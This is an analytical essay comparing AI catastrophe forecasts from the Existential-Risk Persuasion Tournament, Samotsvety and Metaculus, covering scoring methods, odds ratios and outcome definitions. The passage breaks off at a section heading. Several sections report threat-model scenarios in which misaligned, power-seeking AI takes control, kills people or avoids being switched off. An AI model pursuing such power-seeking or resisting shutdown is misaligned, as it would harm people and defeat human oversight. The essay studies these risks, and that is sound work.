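# AI catastrophe forecasts from Samotsvety, Metaculus and the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament compared on matched questions

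## Three sets of forecasts and the size of the gap

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, drive it extinct or take control away from it, usually by 2100. No such catastrophe has happened before, so nobody can calculate the probability from past frequencies, as an insurer can with house fires. Researchers and forecasting groups instead ask people for their informed judgment of the probability, pool the answers and publish the result.

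In the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That same year Samotsvety, a small group of strong forecasters, put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Takeover here means that AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended disempower humanity, whether or not people die. Forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, mostly fall between these two figures.

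In the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a commenter compared Samotsvety's 25% with the tournament's 2.13% for a less severe outcome, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and asked how much weight Samotsvety's other predictions still deserved. Another commenter replied that the two questions were hard to compare directly, but that the gap was large enough to suggest that the groups would disagree widely even on the same question, though it would be hard to work out by how much. The questions differ in outcome, time horizon, condition, averaging method and date.

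### The tournament and its participants

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament was meant to bring together superforecasters and experts in fields that bear on existential risk, two groups with different claims to know something about humanity's future. It covered AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, along with dozens of shorter-run questions.

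The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team recruited thousands of volunteers and each year gave the label to the top 2%. They earned it on short-range questions, with horizons of zero to two years according to a commenter under FRI's announcement, while the XPT asked the same sort of people about a date 78 years away. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser as showing that good data on long-range forecasters do not exist, so nobody knows whether short-range skill carries over.

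The experts typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Two analysts independently sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements. Only about thirty of the experts were classed as AI experts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and worried more about AI than most of his peers, wrote in an account quoted at length on the blog Astral Codex Ten that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, but his account is a reason not to assume that the XPT's "AI experts" build AI systems.

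The published head counts for the tournament are inconsistent. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI about the tournament's AI results, gives 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, and FRI's summary post repeats those numbers. But her results table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Somebody almost certainly swapped the two totals. If there were 89 superforecasters, only one did not answer. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison with Samotsvety, because the medians come only from the people who answered, and 88 superforecasters did.

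FRI describes a four-stage process. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, after which participants again submitted individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's numbers on biological catastrophe, describes these steps. Participants submitted their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

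Each team also wrote up the main arguments its members had made, and FRI paid prizes for good rationales. The hope was that experts would supply knowledge, superforecasters would supply judgment, and the two groups would converge, but they did not. FRI reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although it offered money for persuading others.

Some of this may come from the format. The tournament had 59 questions, and McCluskey recalls that the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned ones and encouraged them to work on others too. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In a comment on FRI's announcement, another participant describes a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive and the participant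 had forgotten the question by then. A commenter there gives drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation. They argue that four months of discussion that moves neither side would be puzzling among ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so among people who look for confirming evidence, and who do so more freely when the risk of embarrassing feedback is more distant. On either explanation, the XPT produced two sets of numbers rather than a consensus, so anyone who cites "the tournament's estimate" has chosen one of them.

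The XPT defined AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.13% chance of happening by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 12%. The XPT defined AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the population below 5,000. The median forecast for that was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

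### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy by scoring forecasts against what happened. A common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and over many questions forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. This does not work for a question about 2100, because few if any of the forecasters will be alive to collect a prize, and nobody could award one if humanity had gone extinct.

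For questions that ran past 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed a year earlier in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two independent panels and asks each person to predict the other panel's median forecast. A forecaster's reward falls as (f − m)² grows, where f is their prediction and m is the other panel's actual median, so the organiser can score predictions without waiting for the event.

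The worry is that people will coordinate on an easy answer. The paper gives an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same figure. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by deviating alone. Suppose, though, that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know at least one player will do so, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Then Bob and Charlie can match Anna only by doing the work themselves, and the high-effort equilibrium is the only one left.

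Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support, though both studies concerned near-term events. In the first, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group with no accuracy incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In the second, panels of highly accurate forecasters estimated the effect of 13 US government policies on COVID-19 deaths and converged on a ranking that the researchers consider sound in hindsight.

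The paper describes ways the method can fail. Forecasters may shade their answers towards a bias they expect in others. They may also ignore something they alone know, because the other panel will not know it. A large panel makes this less likely to matter. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Some people will be lazy, which the authors hope to limit through reputation and visible team discussion.

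For AI risk, the weak point of reciprocal scoring seems to be its assumption that serious work leads everyone to the same answer. After four months of work, the superforecasters' and experts' median forecasts for AI extinction still differed by a factor of eight. Participants therefore had to predict two groups with different views. According to Hadshar, each person gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the reciprocal score came from those predictions. The 0.38% is the median of people's own forecasts, on which that score did not directly depend. The incentive to think hard about AI extinction was therefore real but indirect, and the number itself relied a good deal on honest reporting by people with good records. Calling the 2100 figure an "incentivised forecast" slightly overstates what the design provided.

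Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks, which some people take as a point in favour of the low numbers. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may reflect acquaintance more than insight. When 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups had been almost equally accurate, and that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

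### Samotsvety's survey

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on INFER, a forecasting platform then called Foretell. They later invited people who had very strong track records and wrote sensible comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus. A few members are also superforecasters. Some members joined through social connections, which Lifland acknowledges tilted the group somewhat towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

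Samotsvety made its forecasts after two requests. Lifland had written in a book review that almost all Samotsvety forecasters seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more, though he had expected a lot of scepticism. A reader asked for the actual figures. Separately, the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder, asked the group to forecast three questions about the timing and danger of AGI, meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the world as much. Lifland sent out a survey with five questions, and Samotsvety published the answers of 11 members in September 2022.

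The 25% is the combined answer to the question "What's your probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe?" APS-AI is Joe Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, such a system is very good at important tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people and the environment. The last clause excludes scenarios in which another disaster happens before such AI exists. Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, whereas the XPT used the median. Members' individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

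Samotsvety gave a 38% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, given that AGI arrives by 2070, in response to a question from the FTX Foundation. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so the question also covers disasters other than a misaligned takeover.

Most of the members had at least read Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, although those short of time may have skimmed it or watched a presentation instead. The group went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings. The report breaks the danger into a chain of premises and assigns each a probability, given the ones before. Hadshar lists the first four as they apply by 2070:

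- building APS systems becomes possible and affordable (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%);
- systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%);
- some deployed systems do seek power in ways that cause damage on a very large scale, say above a trillion dollars (65%).

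Multiplied together, these give about 14%. Carlsmith's further steps, from large damage to existential catastrophe, reduce the total to about 5%. Samotsvety's 25% is well above this final estimate, though it covers thirty more years and takeover is a somewhat different event. Samotsvety's members had studied Carlsmith's text together, but they evidently did not just take their number from those discussions.

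The Samotsvety survey was a much lighter exercise than the XPT. It had only eleven forecasters, Samotsvety's post mentions no prizes or scoring, and Lifland could not include rationales because the forecasters lacked the time to write them. But they had spent several weeks on a single long argument about AI, while XPT participants spread their attention over dozens of questions, and about five of the eleven had some expertise in AI. Lifland would trust Samotsvety's aggregate more than one from superforecasters. He says he is biased about the quality of the two groups but is pretty confident based on personal experience.

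The camps are connected. Molly Hickman, who worked on the XPT's data analysis and co-authored the journal article, was one of the eleven.

### Metaculus

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast on public questions, whereas the XPT recruited its participants and Samotsvety invites its members. Users enter a probability and can change it as often as they like while the question is open. The site's community prediction is the public aggregate of these forecasts, with more weight on recent entries. A separate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, weights users by their track record. Because these aggregates change over time, a figure quoted without a date is of little use.

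Because Metaculus is open, its forecasters vary in diligence. Lifland, a rival forecaster, gives Metaculus little weight on AI because he thinks the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guesses that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on AI there have done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. In Metaculus's favor, a commenter under FRI's announcement notes that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, picked out both Samotsvety and Metaculus for strong performance in his 2023 prediction contest, and that both give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The commenter cautions that the sample is small and that community effects may well confound the observation, which seems right.

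Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus put the probability of AI catastrophe, in roughly the XPT's sense, at 6% in the summer of 2022 and had reached 15% by 2023. Hadshar, writing after the tournament, quotes Metaculus at 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of people by 2100, and at 1.9% in the comparison with extinction. The 15% and the 3.99% cannot both be the Metaculus forecast for the same event at about the same time. Most of these figures are higher than the superforecasters', and all of them are lower than Samotsvety's.

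### The questions side by side

| Forecasters | Outcome | Cause | By | Condition | Average | Date | Number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dies within 5 years | AI | 2100 | None | Median | Oct 2022 | 88 | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | Same | AI | 2100 | None | Median | Oct 2022 | 30 | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2100 | None | Median | Oct 2022 | 88 | 0.38% |
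| XPT AI experts | Same | AI | 2100 | None | Median | Oct 2022 | 29 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, follow-up survey | Extinction | Not specified in the wording | 2100 | AGI by 2070 | Median | After Oct 2022 | 78 | 1% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover, with or without deaths | Misaligned AI | 2100 | No catastrophe before APS-AI | Geometric mean of odds, without the two extremes | Sept 2022 | 11 | 25% |
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe | AI, misaligned or not | No date | AGI by 2070 | Same | Sept 2022 | 11 | 38% |
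| Metaculus, in Astral Codex Ten | AI catastrophe, roughly as in the XPT | AI | 2100 | None | Site aggregate | Summer 2022 | Open to all | 6% |
| Metaculus, in Hadshar | Population falls by more than 10% | AI failure | 2100 | None | Site aggregate | 2023 | Open to all | 3.99% |
| Metaculus, in Hadshar | Near-extinction (population falls by at least 95%) | AI failure | 2100 | None | Site aggregate | 2023 | Open to all | 1.9% |

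No two rows from different groups match in every column. The two forecasts people most often compare, 25% and 0.38%, have almost nothing in common except the year 2100.

### Measuring the gap

There are several ways to say how far apart two probabilities are, and the choice matters more than one might expect. The measure used here is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A forecast of 25% corresponds to odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. A forecast of 0.38% corresponds to 0.0038/0.9962, or about 1 to 262. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

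(0.25/0.75) ÷ (0.0038/0.9962) ≈ 87

Dividing the probabilities gives 25/0.38, or about 66. This differs from the odds ratio because 25% is not a small probability. If both probabilities were small, 1 − p would be close to 1 for each, and the two ratios would be nearly equal. The absolute difference is 24.62 percentage points.

Odds are better than probabilities for comparing these forecasts. First, the odds ratio is the same size whether one compares the chances of disaster or of safety. Samotsvety's number implies a 75% chance of no takeover, and the superforecasters' implies a 99.62% chance of no extinction. The ratio of those two probabilities is only 1.33, which looks like near-agreement, but the odds ratio is still 87. Second, odds show how much evidence it would take to move from one forecast to the other. By Bayes' rule, a person updates on new evidence by multiplying their odds by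 the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. If the two questions were the same, someone at 0.38% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 87 to reach 25%. That is between six and seven independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable in the bad case as in the good one.

Differences in percentage points understate disagreement when probabilities are low. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%, a gap of 2.62 points and an odds ratio of 8. Two people who forecast 25% and 27.62% are also 2.62 points apart, but they nearly agree, and their odds ratio is only 1.14.

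How much of the headline gap any one explanation accounts for also depends on the measure. Within the XPT, the forecast rises from 0.38% for extinction to 2.13% for catastrophe. This step covers 1.75 of the gap's 24.62 percentage points, or 7%. In odds, the same step is a factor of 5.7 and reduces the ratio from 87 to 15, which covers 39% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where factors add. For probabilities this small, odds seem the better measure, since they track how far people would have to change their minds.

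Odds ratios are a poor guide to the stakes, however. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, an odds ratio of 200 but a difference of only about 0.02 percentage points. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the two groups gave 2.13% and 12%, an odds ratio of only 6 but a difference of almost 10 points. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should care far more about the second disagreement, even though its odds ratio is smaller.

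Ratios are also sensitive to small changes in probabilities near zero. Compared with a 25% forecast, a superforecaster's estimate of 0.1% gives an odds ratio of 333, while 0.4% gives 83, although the two estimates differ by only 0.3 percentage points. People may not hold such numbers firmly. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points to a passage in the tournament report about a survey of the general public, in which estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who either had settled views or were used to thinking in probabilities, but granted that forecasting of low probabilities is very little studied. Part of a factor of 87 could be an artefact of how people express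 "very unlikely", though nobody has measured how much.

The headline ratio compares two averages, so it leaves out the spread within each group. Samotsvety's answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, an odds ratio of about 350, which is four times the gap between the group and the superforecasters. The superforecasters were no more uniform. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but at the first stage of the tournament one person entered 21.9% and at least one other entered zero.

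## Catastrophe, extinction and takeover

Samotsvety's takeover question and the XPT's catastrophe question cover different events, either of which can happen without the other. Samotsvety's question is about control and sets no death toll, so it would count a future in which misaligned AI systems run the world and everybody lives comfortably under them. The XPT's question counts only deaths, and requires that more than 10% of humanity die within five years, regardless of who is in charge afterwards.

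Extinction is the narrowest outcome and always involves a catastrophe, though the five-year window means this is not obvious at first. If the population shrank by exactly 10% every five years from 2022 to 2100, about 19% of it, or some 1.5 billion people, would be left. To fall below 5,000 by then, it would have to shrink by more than 10% in at least one five-year period, which would count as a catastrophe. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe, but can give takeover a higher or lower probability than either.

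The table sorts six invented cases. Its last column is the outcome in Samotsvety's 38% forecast, an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

| Case | Misaligned takeover | XPT catastrophe | XPT extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes permanent control and leaves people alive | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Misaligned AI takes permanent control and quickly kills all but a few million people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
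| Misaligned AI takes control and kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills a fifth of humanity, and civilisation recovers | No | Yes | No | No |
| A government uses weapons designed by AI, and everyone dies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule the world for ever | No | No | No | Yes |

### Which causes count

Samotsvety's 25% forecast covers only misaligned AI, while its 38% forecast also includes other AI catastrophes. Lifland says disasters other than a misaligned takeover made up a non-negligible part of his own answer, and he guesses the same is true for several other members, though he still assigns most of the probability to takeover.

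The XPT asked whether AI would "cause" the deaths, and participants read this broadly. The team write-ups that Hadshar quotes include a super-pathogen, armed forces that stumble into nuclear war after building AI they don't understand into their strategic planning, and a badly supervised military computer virus that starts a war to prove itself. Some of these scenarios don't require an AI with its own aims.

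This difference cannot help explain the gap, because the XPT allowed more causes, which should have raised its forecasts, and they are still far lower. A later survey gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 AI sceptics, most of them superforecasters from the XPT, to divide the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 among its possible causes. The sceptics' medians were 0.03% for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, 0.02% for AI causing it intentionally, and 0.01% for accidents and side effects, so misuse was about half of the total. In a matching group of 11 people who worried about AI, the medians were 0.5%, 12% and 3%, so misuse was only a small part of the total.

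If the XPT's superforecasters attributed the same share of the risk to misuse as these sceptics did, excluding misuse would cut the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 0.19% and raise the odds ratio with Samotsvety from 87 to about 175.

### The threshold inside the XPT

The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. The second figure is 18% of the first, so they seem to have thought that slightly fewer than one in five AI catastrophes would end in extinction by then. For the AI experts, the ratio was 25%. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual forecaster's view.

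Those ratios are high compared with the ones for other dangers. Superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe 4% and extinction from nuclear weapons 0.074%, a ratio of about 2%. In a survey after the tournament, they gave 0.8% and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, a ratio of just over 1%. They thought AI much less likely than nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but about ten times as likely to cause extinction if it did kill that many. This is a little surprising, given the emphasis in the write-ups on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

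Forecasters who agreed about the probability of catastrophe could still disagree about how likely it was to end in extinction. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put catastrophe at 1.82%, close to the median for all 88, but extinction at only 0.088%, less than a quarter of the full group's figure. By contrast, an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists for comparison, gives the same 5% probability for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for it causing extinction.

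### Arguments about killing nearly everyone

One XPT team thought that the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the rest of civilisation, number about ten thousand, twice the threshold. An AI would have to hunt such people down to cause extinction, and participants saw no reason why it would. They argued that an AI would not search every small island for raw materials, and that a jungle village would pose no threat to an AI trying to avoid being switched off. A third team compared remote peoples to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would also have no reason to exterminate.

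This argument depends on the exact threshold. One team wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. That may be true, but under the XPT's definition, a tribe of 3,000 survivors still counts as extinction. Survivors in a few remote villages would also not change how Metaculus's near-extinction question resolves, because its threshold is a 95% fall in population, which could leave about 400 million people alive.

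Participants also expected people to resist an AI that tried to kill everyone. It would first need chips, mines and robot factories, and humans would try to destroy these while it was acquiring them. One team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as likely opponents. Another noted that AI might also help the defenders, for instance by making countermeasures to a pathogen easier to develop.

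Those who gave higher forecasts replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has yet thought of, or could kill everyone without tracking people down. It might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. This seems the best reply to the argument about remote populations, since the AI would need no motive to find them. But it requires AI that can re-engineer the atmosphere by 2100, which is a demanding assumption. To the argument about human resistance, they replied that defenders would have to succeed every time, because one careless developer would be enough to create the danger.

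The participants Rosenberg and colleagues brought together in 2023 discussed the same question in more detail, under aliases. "Pascal", from the concerned group, expected any system able to kill 60% of people to be clever enough to wait until it could be sure of killing everyone. "Riley", also concerned, thought that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% would not specifically care about sparing the rest, and might kill them for their resources or as a side effect of building. "Kim", a sceptic, saw a tension in the case for extinction, because a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate people and a weaker one is more likely to fail if it tries.

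Pascal and a sceptic called "Flint" found that they could both be swayed by evidence about what share of its resources an AI would need to exterminate humanity. Flint agreed that he would be swayed if the share were less than 0.1%. Pascal doubted that it would be that low after thirty years of 15% annual economic growth, which multiplies the world economy by about 66, unless AI also invented some radical new technology. He thought it fairly likely after thirty years of 30% growth, which multiplies the economy by more than 2,600. On this view, the dispute is more about how powerful AI will become this century than about hiding places.

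These arguments concern the step from mass death to extinction. One XPT team also applied the logistics argument to killing 10% of humanity, but that many people could die even if remote villages survived, and a takeover need not involve killing anyone. The difficulty of killing everyone can explain why the superforecasters' forecast falls from 2.13% for catastrophe to 0.38% for extinction, but it does little to explain why they put catastrophe at 2.13%.

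### The break-even test

Suppose that definitions explained the whole gap, so that Samotsvety and the superforecasters held the same beliefs and had merely answered different questions. The two forecasts would then have to fit together in one person's head. Let q be the share of misaligned takeovers that lead to extinction by 2100, and r the probability that AI causes extinction without a misaligned takeover. Then:

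0.38% = 25% × q + r

Since r cannot be negative, q can be at most 0.38/25, or about 1.5%. The same calculation for catastrophe gives a maximum of 2.13/25, or about 8.5%. Samotsvety's members would have to believe that at least 98.5% of takeovers leave 5,000 or more people alive in 2100, and that at least 91.5% of takeovers never kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

These are upper limits because r is not zero. If misuse makes up half of the 0.38%, as the sceptics' later answers suggest, q falls to about 0.8%. The limits could also be slightly higher, because Samotsvety's 25% assumes no catastrophe before APS-AI. The superforecasters gave 9.05% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Even if any such catastrophe came before APS-AI and ruled out a later takeover, the unconditional chance of takeover would still be 22.7%, and the limits would rise only to 1.7% and 9.4%.

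Samotsvety's survey did not ask how many people would die in a takeover, so whether its members could believe these numbers is a matter of judgment. A takeover might kill few people, because an AI that already controls the world may have no reason to kill anyone. Flint thought subjugation much more likely than extermination. The deaths from a takeover in the 2090s might also come after 2100, too late to count.

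But the argument from human resistance also implies that bloodless takeovers are less likely. If the armed forces of several nuclear powers would attack an AI's factories, a takeover that they noticed in time would probably lead to war. It is therefore hard to argue both that resistance makes extinction unlikely and that more than nine in ten successful takeovers would kill relatively few people, unless AI usually gains control too gradually or quietly for anyone to fight it.

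The little evidence from people with high forecasts also suggests a share well above the 1.5% limit. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project, whose probabilities were otherwise close to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI, which is about 13 times the limit. One concerned participant tentatively put 10% on a takeover without extinction, such as an AI keeping humans alive to trade with distant aliens. Nobody in that group finished the project below 2.4% for existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse almost as complete. So even for this participant, existential catastrophe must have made up at least about a fifth of the combined probability of existential catastrophe and takeover without extinction.

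The 1.5% limit looks implausible as Samotsvety's view. The 8.5% limit is less far-fetched, but it still requires takeovers to be overwhelmingly peaceful. But for the Samotsvety member who gave takeover only 3%, the limits are 13% and 71%, and definitions could easily be the whole explanation.

For the group as a whole, differences in definition explain part of the gap. How much they explain depends on the share of takeovers that kill people. The table shows the odds ratio that would remain under different assumptions about that share. It leaves out deaths from misuse and other causes. Including them would raise Samotsvety's estimate and widen the gap again.

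| Share of takeovers that end in the outcome | Implied probability for Samotsvety | Remaining odds ratio if the outcome is extinction | Remaining odds ratio if the outcome is catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 6.25% | 17 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 37 | 6.6 |
| 75% | 18.75% | 60 | 11 |
| 100% | 25% | 87 | 15 |

If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction and half in catastrophe, Samotsvety's forecasts would still be 17 times the superforecasters' for extinction and almost 7 times theirs for catastrophe.

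### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI asked the same people about several outcomes as part of an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together, usually with neutral moderators, to find out what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. FRI expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

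Over eight weeks, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants a median of 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The main task was to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift people's forecasts for 2100.

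The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either:

- human extinction; or
- an "unrecoverable collapse", beginning before 2100, in which world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million, in either case continuously for at least a million years.

AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022, so misuse of AI could count. Despite its name, this outcome is much closer to the XPT's extinction than to Samotsvety's existential catastrophe. A takeover that left a few billion people alive and working would not qualify. One sceptic calculated that a collapse to $1 trillion would imply that at least about 85% of the population had died.

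The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several members of the concerned group who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to new political attention to AI after GPT-4's release rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Because FRI chose participants for their disagreement, the gap between the groups does not measure the gap between superforecasters and anyone else. The useful evidence is how each group's forecast changes as the outcome gets broader.

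| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% | 333 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of six bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

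When the outcome was broadened from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the sceptics' forecast rose by a factor of eight to ten, while the concerned group's rose by between a quarter and three-fifths. The odds ratio between the groups fell to 47, although the gap grew from about 20 to 31 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a very small number of people would survive, and the size of the remaining odds ratio supports this.

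The same figures are relevant to the break-even test. The concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe was between 60% and 80% of its probability that 60% of people would die, whereas for the sceptics the proportion was about a tenth. The concerned group is separate from Samotsvety, but its forecasts are about the same size, and its members clearly did not reach them by imagining disasters that many people would survive.

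The six bad outcomes come from a survey that one of the participants suggested. Three are the forms of extinction already mentioned (deliberate misuse, intentional action by AI, and accident). The fourth is a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level without extinction. In the last two, the population does not collapse but life becomes miserable, either because people use AI to do great harm or because AI lowers well-being without anyone directing it to. Life counts as miserable if the median country scores below 4 out of 10 on the World Happiness Report's life-evaluation scale. The median country at the time was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

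The sceptics gave these six outcomes together a 7.6% chance by 2100, about 63 times their final forecast for existential catastrophe. Most of the increase has little to do with death or misaligned AI. Their separate medians were 4% for misery through misuse (for instance, under a global surveillance state), 2.5% for unintended misery, 1% for the population halving, and about 0.05% for the three kinds of extinction combined. They were more pessimistic about misery through misuse than the concerned group, which gave it 2%.

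Samotsvety's takeover question excludes misuse. Without the 4% for misuse, the sceptics' figures add up to roughly 3.5%. Medians cannot strictly be added, however, and one sceptic's answers on well-being had to be discarded because of an error in the question. Samotsvety's forecast is 25%, so its odds are about 9 times the sceptics' odds.

The two groups' forecasts were closest over a thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics placed most of their risk after 2100, giving 12% to the following century and 20% to the eight centuries after that. The concerned group gave those periods 3% and 1%.

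Even the broadest of these outcomes omits a takeover that leaves people reasonably content, which would have counted among the survey's good or middling futures. The project's closest question to one about takeover was by what year, if any, AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". But a commenter under FRI's summary asked whether this would include people who choose to defer to AI advisers that serve them well, and FRI notes that not every participant would have seen the change as bad. We also can't infer from a date of 2450 what the sceptics thought about this century, since someone could give a takeover a 25% chance by 2100 and still not expect one to be more likely than not until 2450.

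## Metaculus figures on the tournament's own definitions

Comparing Samotsvety's forecasts with the XPT's requires a guess about how many people a takeover would kill. Comparing Metaculus forecasts with the XPT's does not, because some Metaculus questions are about deaths from AI by 2100 and use almost the same thresholds as the XPT. Unlike others on the site, these questions do not assume that AGI has arrived. Any remaining disagreement between Metaculus and the superforecasters on these questions must come from the dates, the averaging or the forecasters' beliefs.

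### The Ragnarök questions

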